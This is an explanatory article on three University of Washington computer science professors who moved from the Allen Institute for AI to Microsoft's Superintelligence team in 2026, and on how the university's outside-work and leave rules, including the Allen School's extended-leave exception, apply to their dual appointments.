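# University of Washington professors who also work for Microsoft: the March 2026 hires from the Allen Institute for AI

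## The March 2026 hires and what is known of the two jobs

In March 2026 Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, three computer science professors at the University of Washington in Seattle, left the Allen Institute for AI to work for Microsoft. They kept their professorships, so they have dual appointments, meaning that they hold a university faculty position and a company job at the same time. They already had two employers before the move, because the Allen Institute is not part of the university. They went from a nonprofit that gives away its AI models and their training data to a company that builds models for its own customers.

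Two of the institutions involved are named after Paul Allen, the late co-founder of Microsoft, and are easy to confuse. The Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering (the Allen School) is the university's computer science department, and all three professors are on its faculty. It is currently part of the College of Engineering. Bishop (2026) reported in *‘Difficult relationship’* that a university task force recommended in October 2026 that the school split off from the college. The university's leaders will decide in spring 2027.

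The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a separate nonprofit research institute. Allen founded it in 2014, and roughly 200 people worked there in March 2026. Ai2 specializes in fully open models. It publishes each model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), training data, code and evaluation tools so that outsiders can inspect and reproduce the model. GeekWire, the Seattle technology news site that did most of the reporting on the hires, pointed out that most leading AI labs release much less.

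Microsoft set up its Superintelligence team in November 2025 as part of Microsoft AI, which Mustafa Suleyman leads. The team's job is to build Microsoft's own frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability. Its long-range goal is superintelligence, which Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, explained as AI that could be wiser than all of humanity combined. By August 2026, according to GeekWire, the team had produced models for coding, cybersecurity and image generation, among others.

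Tenure is a permanent appointment, which a university can end only for serious cause or in rare circumstances such as a financial emergency. An assistant professor normally does not have tenure yet, and after about six years the university either grants it or lets the person go. A professor on unpaid leave stops doing the job and drawing the salary without resigning. Leave can also be partial. Someone on 60 percent leave does 40 percent of the usual work for 40 percent of the usual pay, and has the rest of the week for another employer.

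When a news report says that a professor is "retaining" a faculty position, the professor may be teaching a full load and consulting for a company one day a week, or may have been away from campus for a year but still have a post to come back to.

### From Ai2 to Microsoft

Ai2 announced on Thursday, March 12, that Farhadi was stepping down as chief executive and that his last day would be March 13. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, who had worked with Farhadi at two earlier companies, was also leaving. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive, a job he had also held in 2022 after the first chief executive, Oren Etzioni, left. Farhadi did not say where he was going. GeekWire expected him to stay on as a professor at the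 Allen School.

The following week, Hajishirzi and Krishna both spoke for Ai2 at a conference in San Jose held by the chip maker Nvidia. Hajishirzi joined Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on a panel about the future of open models.

Microsoft rearranged its AI leadership that same week. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*, the company relieved Suleyman of responsibility for its Copilot assistant and put Jacob Andreou in charge of the consumer and commercial versions. Andreou reports directly to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Suleyman said the new structure would let him put all his energy into superintelligence.

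On March 23, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Hajishirzi, Krishna and Lebrecht into Suleyman's organisation, and that the three professors would keep their positions at the Allen School. Farhadi confirmed his move on LinkedIn the next day. In a post about the hires, Suleyman credited Farhadi with releasing more than 100 models in one year at Ai2 and described Hajishirzi as one of the most cited researchers in her field. Clark thanked the departing researchers and said Ai2 had the people to carry on without them.

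Some weeks later GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft. The six beyond the original four were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. With Hajishirzi, they had been the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's flagship open language model. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the group had joined the Superintelligence team. Part of the group's work there is post-training, the stage at which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

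Ai2's spokesperson referred to "a small number of departures." That is fair as a headcount, since ten people are about a twentieth of the staff, but it is less reassuring because the ten include the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the core of the team that made the institute's best-known model.

### Who the three are

| | Rank at the university | Last role at Ai2 | Reported role at Microsoft |
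|---|---|---|---|
| Ali Farhadi | Professor | Chief executive | Corporate vice president; head of the Superintelligence team by August 2026 |
| Hanna Hajishirzi | Torode Family Professor | Senior research director, co-lead of OLMo | Superintelligence team; no title reported |
| Ranjay Krishna | Assistant professor | Director of the PRIOR team, lead on Molmo | Superintelligence team; no title reported |

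Farhadi works on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. According to his Ai2 staff biography, *Ali Farhadi*, he became a professor in 2012 and first joined the institute in 2015 to lead its vision research. While there he co-founded Xnor.ai, a startup that made deep learning run directly on phones and other devices. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and Farhadi led machine learning work at Apple until he returned to Ai2 as chief executive in July 2023.

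The biography lists Farhadi as a professor at the university "since 2012," with no gap for his years at Apple. MIT Technology Review's 2025 speaker profile, *Ali Farhadi*, uses the same wording, but the two texts are so similar that the profile isn't independent evidence. If the dates are right, Farhadi has already held a senior job at Apple without giving up his professorship. Neither biography gives the amount of leave he took for that job.

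Ai2, the University of Washington and Microsoft had close ties long before Microsoft hired Farhadi. GeekWire's 2023 report *Apple machine learning leader Ali Farhadi named CEO of Allen Institute* names three Ai2 board members who took part in the search that chose him for the job he has now left: Hilf; Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist in Farhadi's department at the University of Washington; and Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft. Farhadi was to hold his Allen School post alongside that job too.

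Hajishirzi's field is natural language processing, which covers software that reads and writes human language. She came to the university as a research professor in electrical engineering and joined the Allen School's full-time faculty in 2018, according to an Allen School announcement (2018). By 2024 she was an associate professor there and senior director of language research at Ai2. Her university homepage, *Hannaneh Hajishirzi*, lists her as Torode Family Professor, an endowed post, with adjunct positions in electrical and computer engineering and in linguistics.

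At Ai2 she co-led OLMo and was one of the lead scientists on a $152 million open-model project that the National Science Foundation and Nvidia are paying for. In a 2024 profile, two years before she joined Microsoft, GeekWire traced her work partly to her belief that the world should know more about powerful AI models than big technology companies disclose.

Krishna is the most junior of the three. A February notice from the university's electrical and computer engineering department (UW ECE, 2026) described him as an assistant professor who co-directed the university's RAIVN lab and directed Ai2's PRIOR team. He also led the development of Molmo, Ai2's family of models that handle images as well as text. The notice advertised a lunch on February 24 where he would talk with a small group about faculty life and career paths. Microsoft hired him a month later.

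Assistant professors ordinarily don't have tenure yet, so he probably has to build his case for it while working for Microsoft. Full and associate professors ordinarily have tenure, so Farhadi and Hajishirzi can fall back on their university jobs.

### Why they left and why Microsoft wanted them

Hilf publicly attributed Farhadi's resignation to money. Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit," and that the board had to weigh whether keeping pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

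A second explanation, from unnamed "people with knowledge of the situation" cited by GeekWire, is that Ai2's main backer was changing how it funded the institute. That backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. It launched publicly in August 2025 under Lynda Stuart, a physician and scientist who had led a protein design institute at the university. The sources said the fund would no longer cover Ai2's overall annual budget and would ask the institute to submit proposals instead. They expected future money to favour practical applications of AI over building open foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other software runs. They also said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

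The fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader programme strategies. The spokesperson did not address the claim about proposals, and a strategy still in development is compatible with the change that the unnamed sources described. GeekWire repeated the account in its later report on the ten departures, again crediting people with knowledge of the situation and citing no document.

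The timing fits the funding explanation reasonably well, but it is only suggestive. Six months before March 12 is the middle of September 2025, a few weeks after the fund's public launch and nearly two months before Microsoft announced the Superintelligence team. That team is therefore very unlikely to have prompted Farhadi's first conversations with Hilf about leaving, although Microsoft's wider push to build its own models was already under way. Publicly, Farhadi cited only the appeal of the new job, which he wrote went beyond what a frontier lab could do alone. GeekWire carried no explanation from Hajishirzi or Krishna.

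Noah Smith, who is also both a University of Washington professor and a senior research director at Ai2, stayed. He leads the $152 million project, whose money does not depend on the fund's change of mind, but that does not by itself explain his staying, since Hajishirzi was also a leader of the project and left. Ai2 was still building models when she and the others left, whatever the fund intends for later years. Clark said in a question-and-answer piece of May 4 that the institute would keep working on open models, and it brought a new computing cluster online for the project at around that time.

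For years Microsoft got its best AI models from OpenAI. The companies' old contract barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Goldman and Kahn reported that the contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured by the amount of computation. A renegotiated deal lifted the restrictions in 2025. Suleyman called the new aim "self-sufficiency," though Microsoft kept its early access to OpenAI's models.

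A company in that position needs people who have trained large models from start to finish, and few such people exist. When the team started, Suleyman said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* that he wanted researchers with more fundamental research skills and that frontier models were "a good year or two" away. He had already hired from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The people from Ai2 differed a little in that they had built competitive models on a nonprofit's budget, which forces a team to use computing time efficiently. Their models were also fully open, so Microsoft could check the quality of their work before making an offer.

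### Farhadi's job at Microsoft

Reports differ on who leads the Superintelligence team, and the answer affects how demanding Farhadi's second job is. In March, GeekWire and Windows Central both reported that Suleyman led the team and that Farhadi was joining as a corporate vice president under him. GeekWire still described the team as Suleyman's when it counted the ten departures. But its August 27 profile of Farhadi, based on an interview that week, called Farhadi the head of the team.

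GeekWire did not report a handover. Suleyman may have passed the team to Farhadi over the summer, or he may still run Microsoft AI as a whole while Farhadi runs the team within it. In the second case, a reporter could reasonably call either man the team's leader.

A Microsoft researcher's blog somewhat supports the idea that Farhadi has bosses inside Microsoft AI. Langford (2026), in *The End of AI Frontiers*, wrote in November that Microsoft had moved his research group of about 50 people into Microsoft AI in early September. He described the division's leadership as "ex-Inflection," a background Farhadi does not share. Suleyman founded the startup Inflection, and he and Karén Simonyan, the Superintelligence team's chief scientist, came to Microsoft from there in the same deal.

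Langford also complained that these leaders believe in making models bigger and are "aggressively not research" in outlook. He was writing about the end of a group he had helped create, so some bitterness is to be expected. Suleyman had also told Axios the opposite about the people he wanted. But if Langford is even partly right, the job at Microsoft is further from a professor's ordinary work than the job at Ai2 was.

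Farhadi told GeekWire that he spends his days setting priorities, putting off a long list of worthwhile projects, and earning the trust of the people he manages. The team's main task is to build general and specialised models, including a healthcare model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic from the clinic's patient data. Farhadi called himself "a big advocate of open source" and did not rule out an open model from Microsoft, but GeekWire saw no sign of one in the near term.

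This is an executive job and would be hard to do on the side. That also affects the university's paperwork, because the rules on outside work treat management jobs separately.

### What the public record shows about the university jobs

Neither the university nor Microsoft has published a leave percentage for any of the three, and it is not public whether they are on leave at all. Farhadi seems unlikely to be running a frontier model team on top of a full-time professorship. In covering the departures, GeekWire quoted or cited Microsoft, Ai2 and the fund, but quoted nobody speaking for the university. In March it originally wrote only that the three were "expected" to join Microsoft while keeping their faculty positions.

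Later evidence supports the forecast, more strongly for some than for others, and most clearly for Krishna. On September 30, six months after the move, *Five faculty members receive NSF CAREER Awards* (White, 2026), a post on the Allen School's blog, counted him among five of its faculty who had won a major grant for early-career researchers. The National Science Foundation's grant record, *CAREER*, lists Krishna as principal investigator and the University of Washington as the institution holding the $348,442, with an end date of May 2031. He very probably applied before he joined Microsoft, since such reviews take months. But the school still presented him as one of its faculty in the autumn, and it had attached his name to a project with almost five years left to run.

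He was also still supervising students, at least on paper. *Towards Grounded Visual Understanding in Vision–Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the university, lists "Assistant Professor Ranjay Krishna" as co-chair of the supervisory committee. The library record for the thesis is dated August 11, nearly five months after he started at Microsoft. The same page lists the other co-chair, Alexander Ratner, as an *affiliate* assistant professor, a title universities generally give to people whose main job is elsewhere. Krishna's title has no such qualifier, so if the page is accurate, he had not moved to a looser, courtesy affiliation with the school.

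None of this shows how many hours he spends there. A student who finishes in August has usually done most of the work by March, and professors on leave commonly keep advising their students until they finish.

GeekWire's August profile referred to Farhadi in the present tense as a professor at the university. He also sat on the reading committee for Zhang's thesis, the small group of faculty who read and approve the final text. Reading a thesis takes a few days, so the committee seat is a sign of little more than a continuing connection to the university.

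There is less public evidence about Hajishirzi than about the others. GeekWire reported in March that she would keep her university position, and her homepage gives her university title. But the homepage also lists her as a senior research director at Ai2 and doesn't mention Microsoft, so it apparently hasn't been updated since the move and can't confirm her status after March. There is no particular reason to doubt that she is still a professor.

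None of the reporting covers whether any of the three taught a course in autumn 2026, and an empty schedule would prove little, since professors often go a term without teaching. Pay would be better evidence of how much leave each has taken. Unpaid leave cuts a salary in proportion, so a professor on 80 percent leave would earn a fifth of the usual amount, and the State of Washington publishes the pay of its employees, including university faculty. The 2026 figures will combine nearly three months at Ai2 with nine at Microsoft, so 2027 will be the first full calendar year of the new arrangement.

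## The University of Washington's limits on outside work

Even without pay figures, the university's written rules give a fair idea of how much time a professor can spend working for Microsoft. The main one is Executive Order 57, the *Outside Professional Work Policy*, which governs paid work that faculty do for anyone other than the university. The policy dates from 1949 and was last revised in May 2015. It is not among the policy changes that the University of Washington (2026) has listed since November 2025, so the 2015 text was in force when Microsoft hired the three professors and still is.

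The order is based on the principle that full-time faculty owe the university full-time effort. They need permission to work for pay elsewhere, and the university can refuse it.

### The state ethics law behind the order

University of Washington professors are state employees, and Washington's ethics law bars state employees from taking outside pay unless the arrangement meets several conditions. The conditions listed in the Washington State Executive Ethics Board's *Compensation for Outside Activities* (2025) include that the employee must actually do the work, must not disclose confidential information, and must not have used a state position to create the job. The work must also fall outside the employee's official duties, which may be hard to show for a professor who studies AI models on campus and then takes a job building them.

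In 2005 the legislature let universities avoid the conditions by replacing parts of the ethics law with their own written procedures. Universities that did so had to set up a full system for disclosing, reviewing and approving outside work, and make sure that faculty still did their university jobs. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SHB 1806* (2005), the success of a university invention in the marketplace often depends on the continued involvement of the professor who came up with it. The amendment passed both chambers with no votes against.

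The University of Washington's Executive Order 57 lets the university approve an outside job that fails one or more of the usual conditions, as long as the work is consistent with the university's interests and the public's. The governor approved the university's revised policies in 2007, according to the university's *State Ethics Act of 2005*. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5854* (2022) proposed moving the power to approve such policies from the governor to each university's governing board, which now holds it.

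Under the current statute, *RCW 42.52.220* (Washington State Legislature, 2025), a professor who follows the university's procedure is considered to have complied with the parts of the ethics law that the procedure replaces. A professor who takes a company's money without approval loses that protection. The legislature has authorized the state's ethics board to investigate complaints, impose fines and recommend that an employer suspend or remove someone.

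Approval also brings a few small freedoms. For example, Farhadi could answer a Microsoft email from his campus office, but he could not run a Microsoft experiment on the university's lab hardware or get a student to help with one.

### One day a week

Full-time faculty may consult for pay on at most 13 calendar days in each academic quarter, an average of one day a week. They need approval in advance, and the university decides case by case. It can let a professor use more days in one quarter and fewer in another, as long as teaching and grant work don't suffer.

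The guidance page from the university's Office of Research, *Outside Professional Work for Compensation (Form 1460)*, converts the limit into yearly totals. The totals depend on whether a professor has a 12-month appointment or a 9-month one, which leaves the summer free. The right-hand column is five days for every week.

| Full-time appointment | Outside days allowed | Weekdays in the period |
|---|---|---|
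| 12-month, whole year | 52 | about 260 |
| 9-month, during the academic year | 39 | about 195 |
| 9-month, during the summer | 65 | about 65 |

A professor on a 9-month appointment can therefore work for a company nearly full time in the summer, but must drop back to one day a week in September.

The University of Washington counts eight hours of outside work, including travel, as one day, and working longer than that within 24 hours still counts as one day. In the university's example, a professor who makes a one-hour call every week for eight weeks and then visits the company once has used two days. The College of Built Environments' *CBE Guidance* is stricter and counts any day with some paid effort towards the 13, so the same professor would have used nine. The three professors work in a different college, so the central office's method more likely applies to them.

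### Form 1460 and who signs it

Professors apply using the University of Washington's *Request for Approval of Outside Professional Work for Compensation (Form 1460)* (2026). They need a separate form for each organisation for each July-to-June year. If the three followed the rules, they each filed one form before starting at Microsoft in the spring and another for the year that began on July 1. The current version dates from May 2026, so their first forms would have been on an older version.

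Applicants describe the work, give its dates and the number of days, and state what percentage of a full-time university job they will hold while doing it. They disclose whether students or other university employees will take part and whether the company funds their research on campus. If the job involves original research, they must explain why they aren't doing it at the university under a research contract. They must also disclose likely inventions, because the university has claims to some of them.

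The head of the professor's department signs first, then the dean. For these three, that would mean the head of the Allen School and the dean of engineering. Both certify that the work won't interfere with the professor's main obligations to the university, and that it doesn't duplicate the professor's university duties or fall within the scope of a grant the professor holds there. The second assurance is harder to give for AI researchers whom a company has hired to do AI research.

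A dean has the last word on simple consulting. The order sends four kinds of request on to the Provost, the university's chief academic officer:

- those with a potential conflict of interest, meaning a clash between private gain and duty to the university;
- those where the professor has equity in the organisation, a management interest in it or a job as its employee;
- those where the professor has a continuing scientific or other deep involvement with it;
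- those for government bodies.

Being a Microsoft employee is enough to send a request to the Provost, whatever the person's rank in the company.

The Provost seems to delegate much of this work. The Director of Compliance in the Office of Research reviews the more involved cases, according to the university's guidance, and the office routinely attaches conditions to its approvals. Simple requests can go through in about three business days, according to the university's guidance for the College of Built Environments. A request to work for Microsoft's Superintelligence team would probably take longer.

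### Involvement deeper than consulting

The order has a separate section on work for companies that goes further than giving advice. Any of five things triggers a closer review:

1. extensive consulting with a for-profit business, a startup or their prospective investors;
2. substantial equity in a company whose business is close to the professor's academic field;
3. a line management position, which means authority over a company's staff and their work;
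4. taking part in the company's day-to-day operations;
5. a key, continuing role in its scientific and technical work.

The professor then has to disclose the nature of the relationship, how much time it will take in the short and long term, and what the company pays, including equity. The request must also describe the expected benefits to the company, the professor and the university.

The professor's department head and dean weigh those benefits against the possible harm. They consider whether the job would interfere with the professor's university work, damage morale, distort academic programmes or the direction students take, or stop the results of university research from being freely available. The job must also fit within the limit of 13 days a quarter, which covers consulting and deeper involvement combined, so disclosing a deeper involvement does not add days.

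The last item in the supervisors' list matters most for the Microsoft hires. Supervisors should not approve line management, day-to-day operational or key continuing technical roles for anyone with a full-time academic appointment. A professor "might normally" stay at the university while doing such work only if the university cuts the appointment "by a fraction consistent with the level of activities." The order gives no formula for the fraction. A professor with a reduced appointment still has the same ethical obligations to the university.

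This restriction applies to the kind of job as well as the hours. Under the normal rule, a professor who managed a company's research group one day a week would have to give up part of the university appointment, even though the work would be within the 13 days.

Professors on unpaid leave still need approval because, according to the order, the public continues to see them as representing the university. Anyone approved for deeper involvement must also give their supervisor a summary of the year's activities by November 15, with a copy to the Provost. The first deadline after the three professors joined Microsoft was in November 2026.

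### Farhadi's job under these rules

The university has not published its decisions on the three professors, so how the rules apply to them has to be inferred from their wording. The inference is fairly safe for Farhadi. In August, GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) described him as a corporate vice president who heads a team that builds frontier models. That is line management, and running the team day to day is participation in operations. Setting its technical priorities is probably also a key role in its scientific work. Any one of these would normally rule out a full-time professorship.

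The number of days allowed supports the same conclusion. Suppose the Microsoft job takes five days a week for 46 weeks, or 230 days a year. The 52 days allowed on a 12-month appointment would cover less than a quarter of that. The 104 days allowed on a 9-month appointment would cover less than half, and most of them fall in the summer. From September to June, Farhadi could give his team one day a week, which isn't enough to run it. Working in the evenings would not help much, since eight hours of evening work count as a day.

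Under University of Washington guidance, the school will generally not approve days of outside work beyond the limit. A professor who needs more must take leave or make some "other arrangement" with the school. So Farhadi most likely has a much reduced appointment or is on leave for most or all of his university job.

Nobody has reported Hajishirzi's or Krishna's titles at Microsoft, but the same rule can cover them even if they aren't managers, because the University of Washington's form gives being an employee as its example of taking part in day-to-day operations. They could avoid the rule only if Microsoft used them as occasional advisers, and the reporting says they joined the company.

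The order does leave room for exceptions. It uses "should" and "normally" where a flat ban would use "must," and its central rule appears in a list of issues for supervisors to consider. It also cites a "need for flexibility" and lets supervisors interpret the policy for their own unit. The head of the Allen School could therefore argue that a small research role at Microsoft calls for only a small cut in a professor's appointment, or conceivably none. That argument would be much harder to make for Farhadi, because the university would have to set aside both the rule on management jobs and the limit on days.

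### Unpaid leave and the two-year limit

One of the two ways to reduce a university appointment is to permanently cut the percentage of a full-time job that the professor's contract specifies. The University of Washington's *Reduced Responsibility, Leave Without Pay, Roster FTE Options for Professorial Track Faculty* (2025), a guide for the School of Public Health, explains that this percentage can't go below 50 and that faculty would typically use up their unpaid leave first. A professor at the minimum would still have to work half-time for the university, which is too much for someone with a full-time job at Microsoft.

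The second way is full or partial unpaid leave, after which the university expects the professor to return to their usual percentage of full-time work. Professors on leave for more than half of their job lose the right to vote in faculty decisions. Those who keep working at least 5 percent of a full-time job remain eligible for benefits. Leave is therefore the more likely arrangement for Farhadi, and probably for the other two.

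On the University of Washington's *Unpaid Leave of Absence Request Form* (2025), professors enter the percentage of leave and indicate whether they have an approved Form 1460 for outside work. Those who want partial leave also have to describe which regular duties they will cut. If the professors working for Microsoft are on leave, their completed forms would show these details.

The University of Washington's *Faculty Leave and Vacations* (2026) normally limits leave to two consecutive years, with the dean's approval. The professor must then return to the full appointment for at least one academic year before taking more leave, unless the Provost grants an exception. This version dates from June 2026, three months after the hires, but the School of Public Health's guide shows that the university was already applying a two-year limit in 2025.

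The University of Washington's *Leave without pay* (2026) limits faculty on 9-month appointments to six consecutive quarters of leave and those on 12-month appointments to eight. A leave that covers any part of a quarter counts as a whole quarter, whether it is partial or full, so a professor on 10 percent leave reaches the limit as quickly as one on full leave.

If the three began their leave in the spring quarter of 2026 and had taken none just before, they would reach the limit at the end of the winter quarter of 2028 on either type of appointment. Krishna may face another restriction, because the university generally doesn't allow unpaid leave for personal reasons during the year of a professor's tenure review. The rule is unclear about whether leave for an outside job counts as personal.

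The University of Washington also warns faculty not to use leave in a way that changes their "fundamental appointment relationship" with the university. Holding two jobs for many years is hard to reconcile with that warning. But Farhadi already had a demanding outside job before Microsoft hired him, running Ai2 from July 2023 to March 2026, about eight months longer than the standard limit. If he was on leave for that job, even partial leave, he should have returned to his full university appointment in 2025 unless the Provost had granted him an exception.

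## How long Allen School faculty may stay on leave with a company

Farhadi ran Ai2 for longer than the university's two-year limit on leave, but he may not have needed the Provost to make an exception for him, because the Allen School has a standing one. Its professors can apply for extended leave to do outside work for four years, six years or indefinitely, depending on how much of the university job they give up.

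The full rules are in an appendix to the Allen School's *10-Year Self-Study*, which the school wrote in 2022 for a review committee. The arrangement had an eight-year track record by January 2024, according to *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024), an article from UIDP, a membership organisation for universities and companies that do research together.

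### Why the school wanted an exception

The main argument for a short limit is that a professor on leave keeps a post that the university could otherwise give to somebody who would teach full-time. The Allen School accepts this in the text of its own exception, but it argued that it had no immediate need to reclaim the salaries of people on leave. The state legislature had been paying it to expand, from 289 degrees in 2011–12 to 738 in 2021–22, and the money for new professors had arrived faster than the school could hire them.

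This argument addresses the worry about money better than the worry about teaching. Elsewhere in the self-study, the school reported that slow hiring had led to oversized classes and a reliance on temporary instructors. The number of degrees per tenure-track professor rose from 6.7 to 10 in six years, and every professor on leave adds to the shortage of faculty. The argument also depended on timing, because the school expected its reserves to shrink rapidly as hiring caught up. It agreed to review the exception early if its circumstances changed.

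The school also feared losing these professors altogether. Companies had begun to offer professors jobs that were more involved than consulting and lasted longer than two years. The school's salaries had apparently fallen behind those of its peers, and each new professor cost about $750,000 in start-up money. Ed Lazowska, the Allen School professor who sat on Ai2's board when it hired Farhadi as chief executive, told UIDP that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero."

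The school's exception describes several situations in which two years is too short. Some AI research needs computing power, data and teams of engineers that a university can't provide. A company may want a professor to set up a Seattle lab and hand it over once it is running. A company that buys a professor's startup may require the professor to stay for some years, as may have happened when Apple bought Farhadi's Xnor.ai.

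The Microsoft hires fit the argument about computing power best. That argument depends on some of the benefit coming back to campus, and anyone asking for extended leave has to explain how it will.

### The three levels of leave

The exception is for tenured and tenure-track professors whose main appointment is in the Allen School. The ordinary university rules apply for the first two years of any leave. After that, the limit depends on the percentage of leave. The totals in this table include the first two years.

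| Leave | Total time allowed | Rank required | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–33% | No preset end | Assistant, associate or full professor | Two courses a year, in different quarters |
| 34–50% | Six years | Associate or full professor | One and a half courses a year on average |
| 51% or more | Four years | Associate or full professor | No set number of courses |

These figures imply that a full load is three courses a year, since someone who is two-thirds present teaches two.

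A professor on 33 percent leave can work for the company about 1.7 days a week. That is only a little more than the one day a week that full-time faculty can already spend on consulting, and a professor on leave can't add a consulting day. But the university job stays nearly normal, because the professor is on campus for two-thirds of the working week throughout the academic year and continues to do committee work and work with graduate students.

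A professor on 50 percent leave has a teaching load of one and a half courses a year, and can either teach two courses one year and one the next or pay to be released from the half course. The courses must be undergraduate courses or graduate courses that count towards the school's qualifying requirement for PhD students. A professor can also negotiate different but equivalent duties if the school's executive committee agrees.

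A professor on leave of 51 percent or more has mostly research duties. The professor must co-advise graduate students and meet them regularly in person, maintain an active research programme, and help assess job candidates in their own field. A professor could apparently meet these requirements without teaching a course for four years.

Someone who leads a team at Microsoft would almost certainly need this level of leave, probably at the upper end. The main text of the self-study describes it as "80%-100% leave," although the formal rule starts at 51 percent.

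Leaves of 34 percent or more have some lesser drawbacks. The professor gets lower priority for teaching advanced graduate courses, which are usually the closest to a researcher's own work, and for endowed chairs. The text does not provide for taking away a chair that somebody already holds, such as Hajishirzi's. The school also counts a year or more of such leave as a sabbatical when it ranks later sabbatical requests.

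### What happens when the time runs out

A professor who has spent six years on a 50 percent leave can return to full-time work or cut the leave to 33 percent. With permission from the school's director, the dean and the Provost, the professor can instead permanently reduce the appointment to as little as half of a full-time job. A half-time professor doesn't need leave to spend the other half of the week at a company, so this arrangement can last indefinitely.

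Getting the full post back is much harder than giving it up. The faculty must carry out a full review and vote. The school must have the money and a place in its hiring plan, and both the director and the dean must agree. The school can refuse without giving a reason.

A permanent cut in hours can also affect a professor's insurance, retirement benefits and the value of their tenure, according to the University of Washington's guide for its School of Public Health. For example, the university can re-employ retired faculty for up to 40 percent of the post they held at retirement, so someone who retires from a half-time post can come back for only 20 percent of a full-time job. A half-time professor still has to do research, teach and serve on committees.

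The rule is harsher for leave of 51 percent or more. After four years, a professor who wants to stay on such leave has to resign, giving up tenure, and can seek an appointment as a "Distinguished Affiliate." The school offers this courtesy title, which carries no guaranteed pay, to people who continue to have a distinguished involvement with it.

Many company researchers have an affiliate title. In 2022 the school had 31 affiliate professors from Microsoft alone. Unlike a professor on leave, a Distinguished Affiliate has no job to return to, but can ask the school for a regular professorship at half-time or more. The school may skip the usual open competition, but the request still needs a full faculty review and vote, funding, a place in the hiring plan, and the support of the director and the dean.

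### Approval, review and the leave clock

The school considers leave one year at a time, so a four-year leave requires four separate approvals. The dean normally makes the final decision on a leave within the two-year limit. An extended leave needs approval from the director, the dean, and the Provost or the Provost's designee, and any of them can refuse it even if the professor meets all the criteria.

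Professors should tell the director by March 15 that they want leave in the next academic year, and submit the paperwork by April 15. The Microsoft hires became public on March 23, so any requests for 2026–27 were probably made close to the March deadline or after it, but the school also accepts requests made as soon as the need becomes known. The school automatically denies leave if a professor files the paperwork late or ignores emails from the director's assistant.

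The school can also refuse leave if too many faculty are already away and it can't cover their courses. UIDP counted 19 of the school's 75 tenure-track faculty, about a quarter, in joint jobs with companies in January 2024, so the school could realistically refuse leave for this reason.

During any leave, the university must remain the professor's "primary long-term employment commitment," and applicants must make a convincing case that it does. Farhadi would find that awkward to argue, since he has held a senior post at Apple, Ai2 or Microsoft almost continuously since 2020.

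A professor must also pass the school's normal annual merit review to stay on leave. Those on 34 percent leave or more have a second yearly review, which covers their research, their students' progress, their undergraduate teaching and their involvement in the school, including how they mentor junior colleagues. In 2022 the Allen School called these reviews rigorous but said that it was "still struggling" to keep people on partial leave deeply involved and that it was changing the process every year.

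After an extended leave, a professor must work three consecutive academic years at 100 percent, rather than the university's usual one, before the Allen School restarts its count of years on leave. In the school's example, a professor takes 80 percent leave for two years and 50 percent leave for three, returns for one year, and then goes on leave again. The school counts the new leave as the sixth year of leave.

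The example also shows that years at different levels of leave count toward the same total. A professor who spends four years on an 80 percent leave could then take at most two more years at 50 percent, not six. The rules contain no exception for a change of employer, so moving from one company to another apparently doesn't restart the count.

### Whether the 2022 rules still apply

The self-study is marked as a draft, and its copy of the exception has blank signature lines for the director, the dean and the Provost. Even so, an exception was almost certainly in force, because the text states that all three offices approved it and the self-study lists six organisations where faculty were then using it. The signed version could differ in its details.

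The Allen School planned to assess the policy during the 2022–23 academic year, and the exception calls for a faculty review after three years. The latest public account since the planned assessment, a January 2024 UIDP article, confirms that the ordinary rules still covered the first two years, a 33 percent leave still had no time limit, and the school still renewed leaves annually.

UIDP wrote that professors could take leave of up to 50 percent for "up to four years," while the 2022 text allows six years in total. The most likely explanation is that UIDP counted only the four-year extension and not the two ordinary years before it, since its previous sentences deal with what happens after the first two years. The school may instead have cut the total to four years after its assessment.

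The University of Washington's June 2026 leave rules still let the Provost grant exceptions, so the Allen School's arrangement could continue. The latest complete public version of that arrangement is from 2022, and any leave dates for the Microsoft hires depend on that version.

### Leaves that began in spring 2026

A professor on a 9-month appointment who began their first leave in spring quarter 2026 would reach the University of Washington's ordinary limit at the end of winter quarter, in March 2028. The table shows how much longer the professor could stay on leave under the Allen School's exception.

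| Leave | When the exception becomes necessary | Last quarter allowed | Choices after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | After winter 2028 | No fixed end | Continue for as long as the school renews the leave |
| 50% | After winter 2028 | Winter 2032 | Return, cut the leave to 33%, or permanently reduce the post |
| 80% | After winter 2028 | Winter 2030 | Return, take a smaller leave, or resign and seek Distinguished Affiliate status |

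A professor who stayed on 80 percent leave until March 2030 would then need to work full-time for three academic years, 2030–31 through 2032–33, before becoming eligible for a new leave in autumn 2033. One who returned at the ordinary limit in March 2028 would need only one full academic year back and could go on leave again in autumn 2029.

These dates assume that the school counts 12 months as a year of leave. If it counts academic years, the spring quarter of 2026 could count as a full year. The 80 percent leave would then end in summer 2029 and the 50 percent leave in summer 2031. If the school did cut the total for a 50 percent leave to four years, that leave would end in 2030, two years earlier than the table shows.

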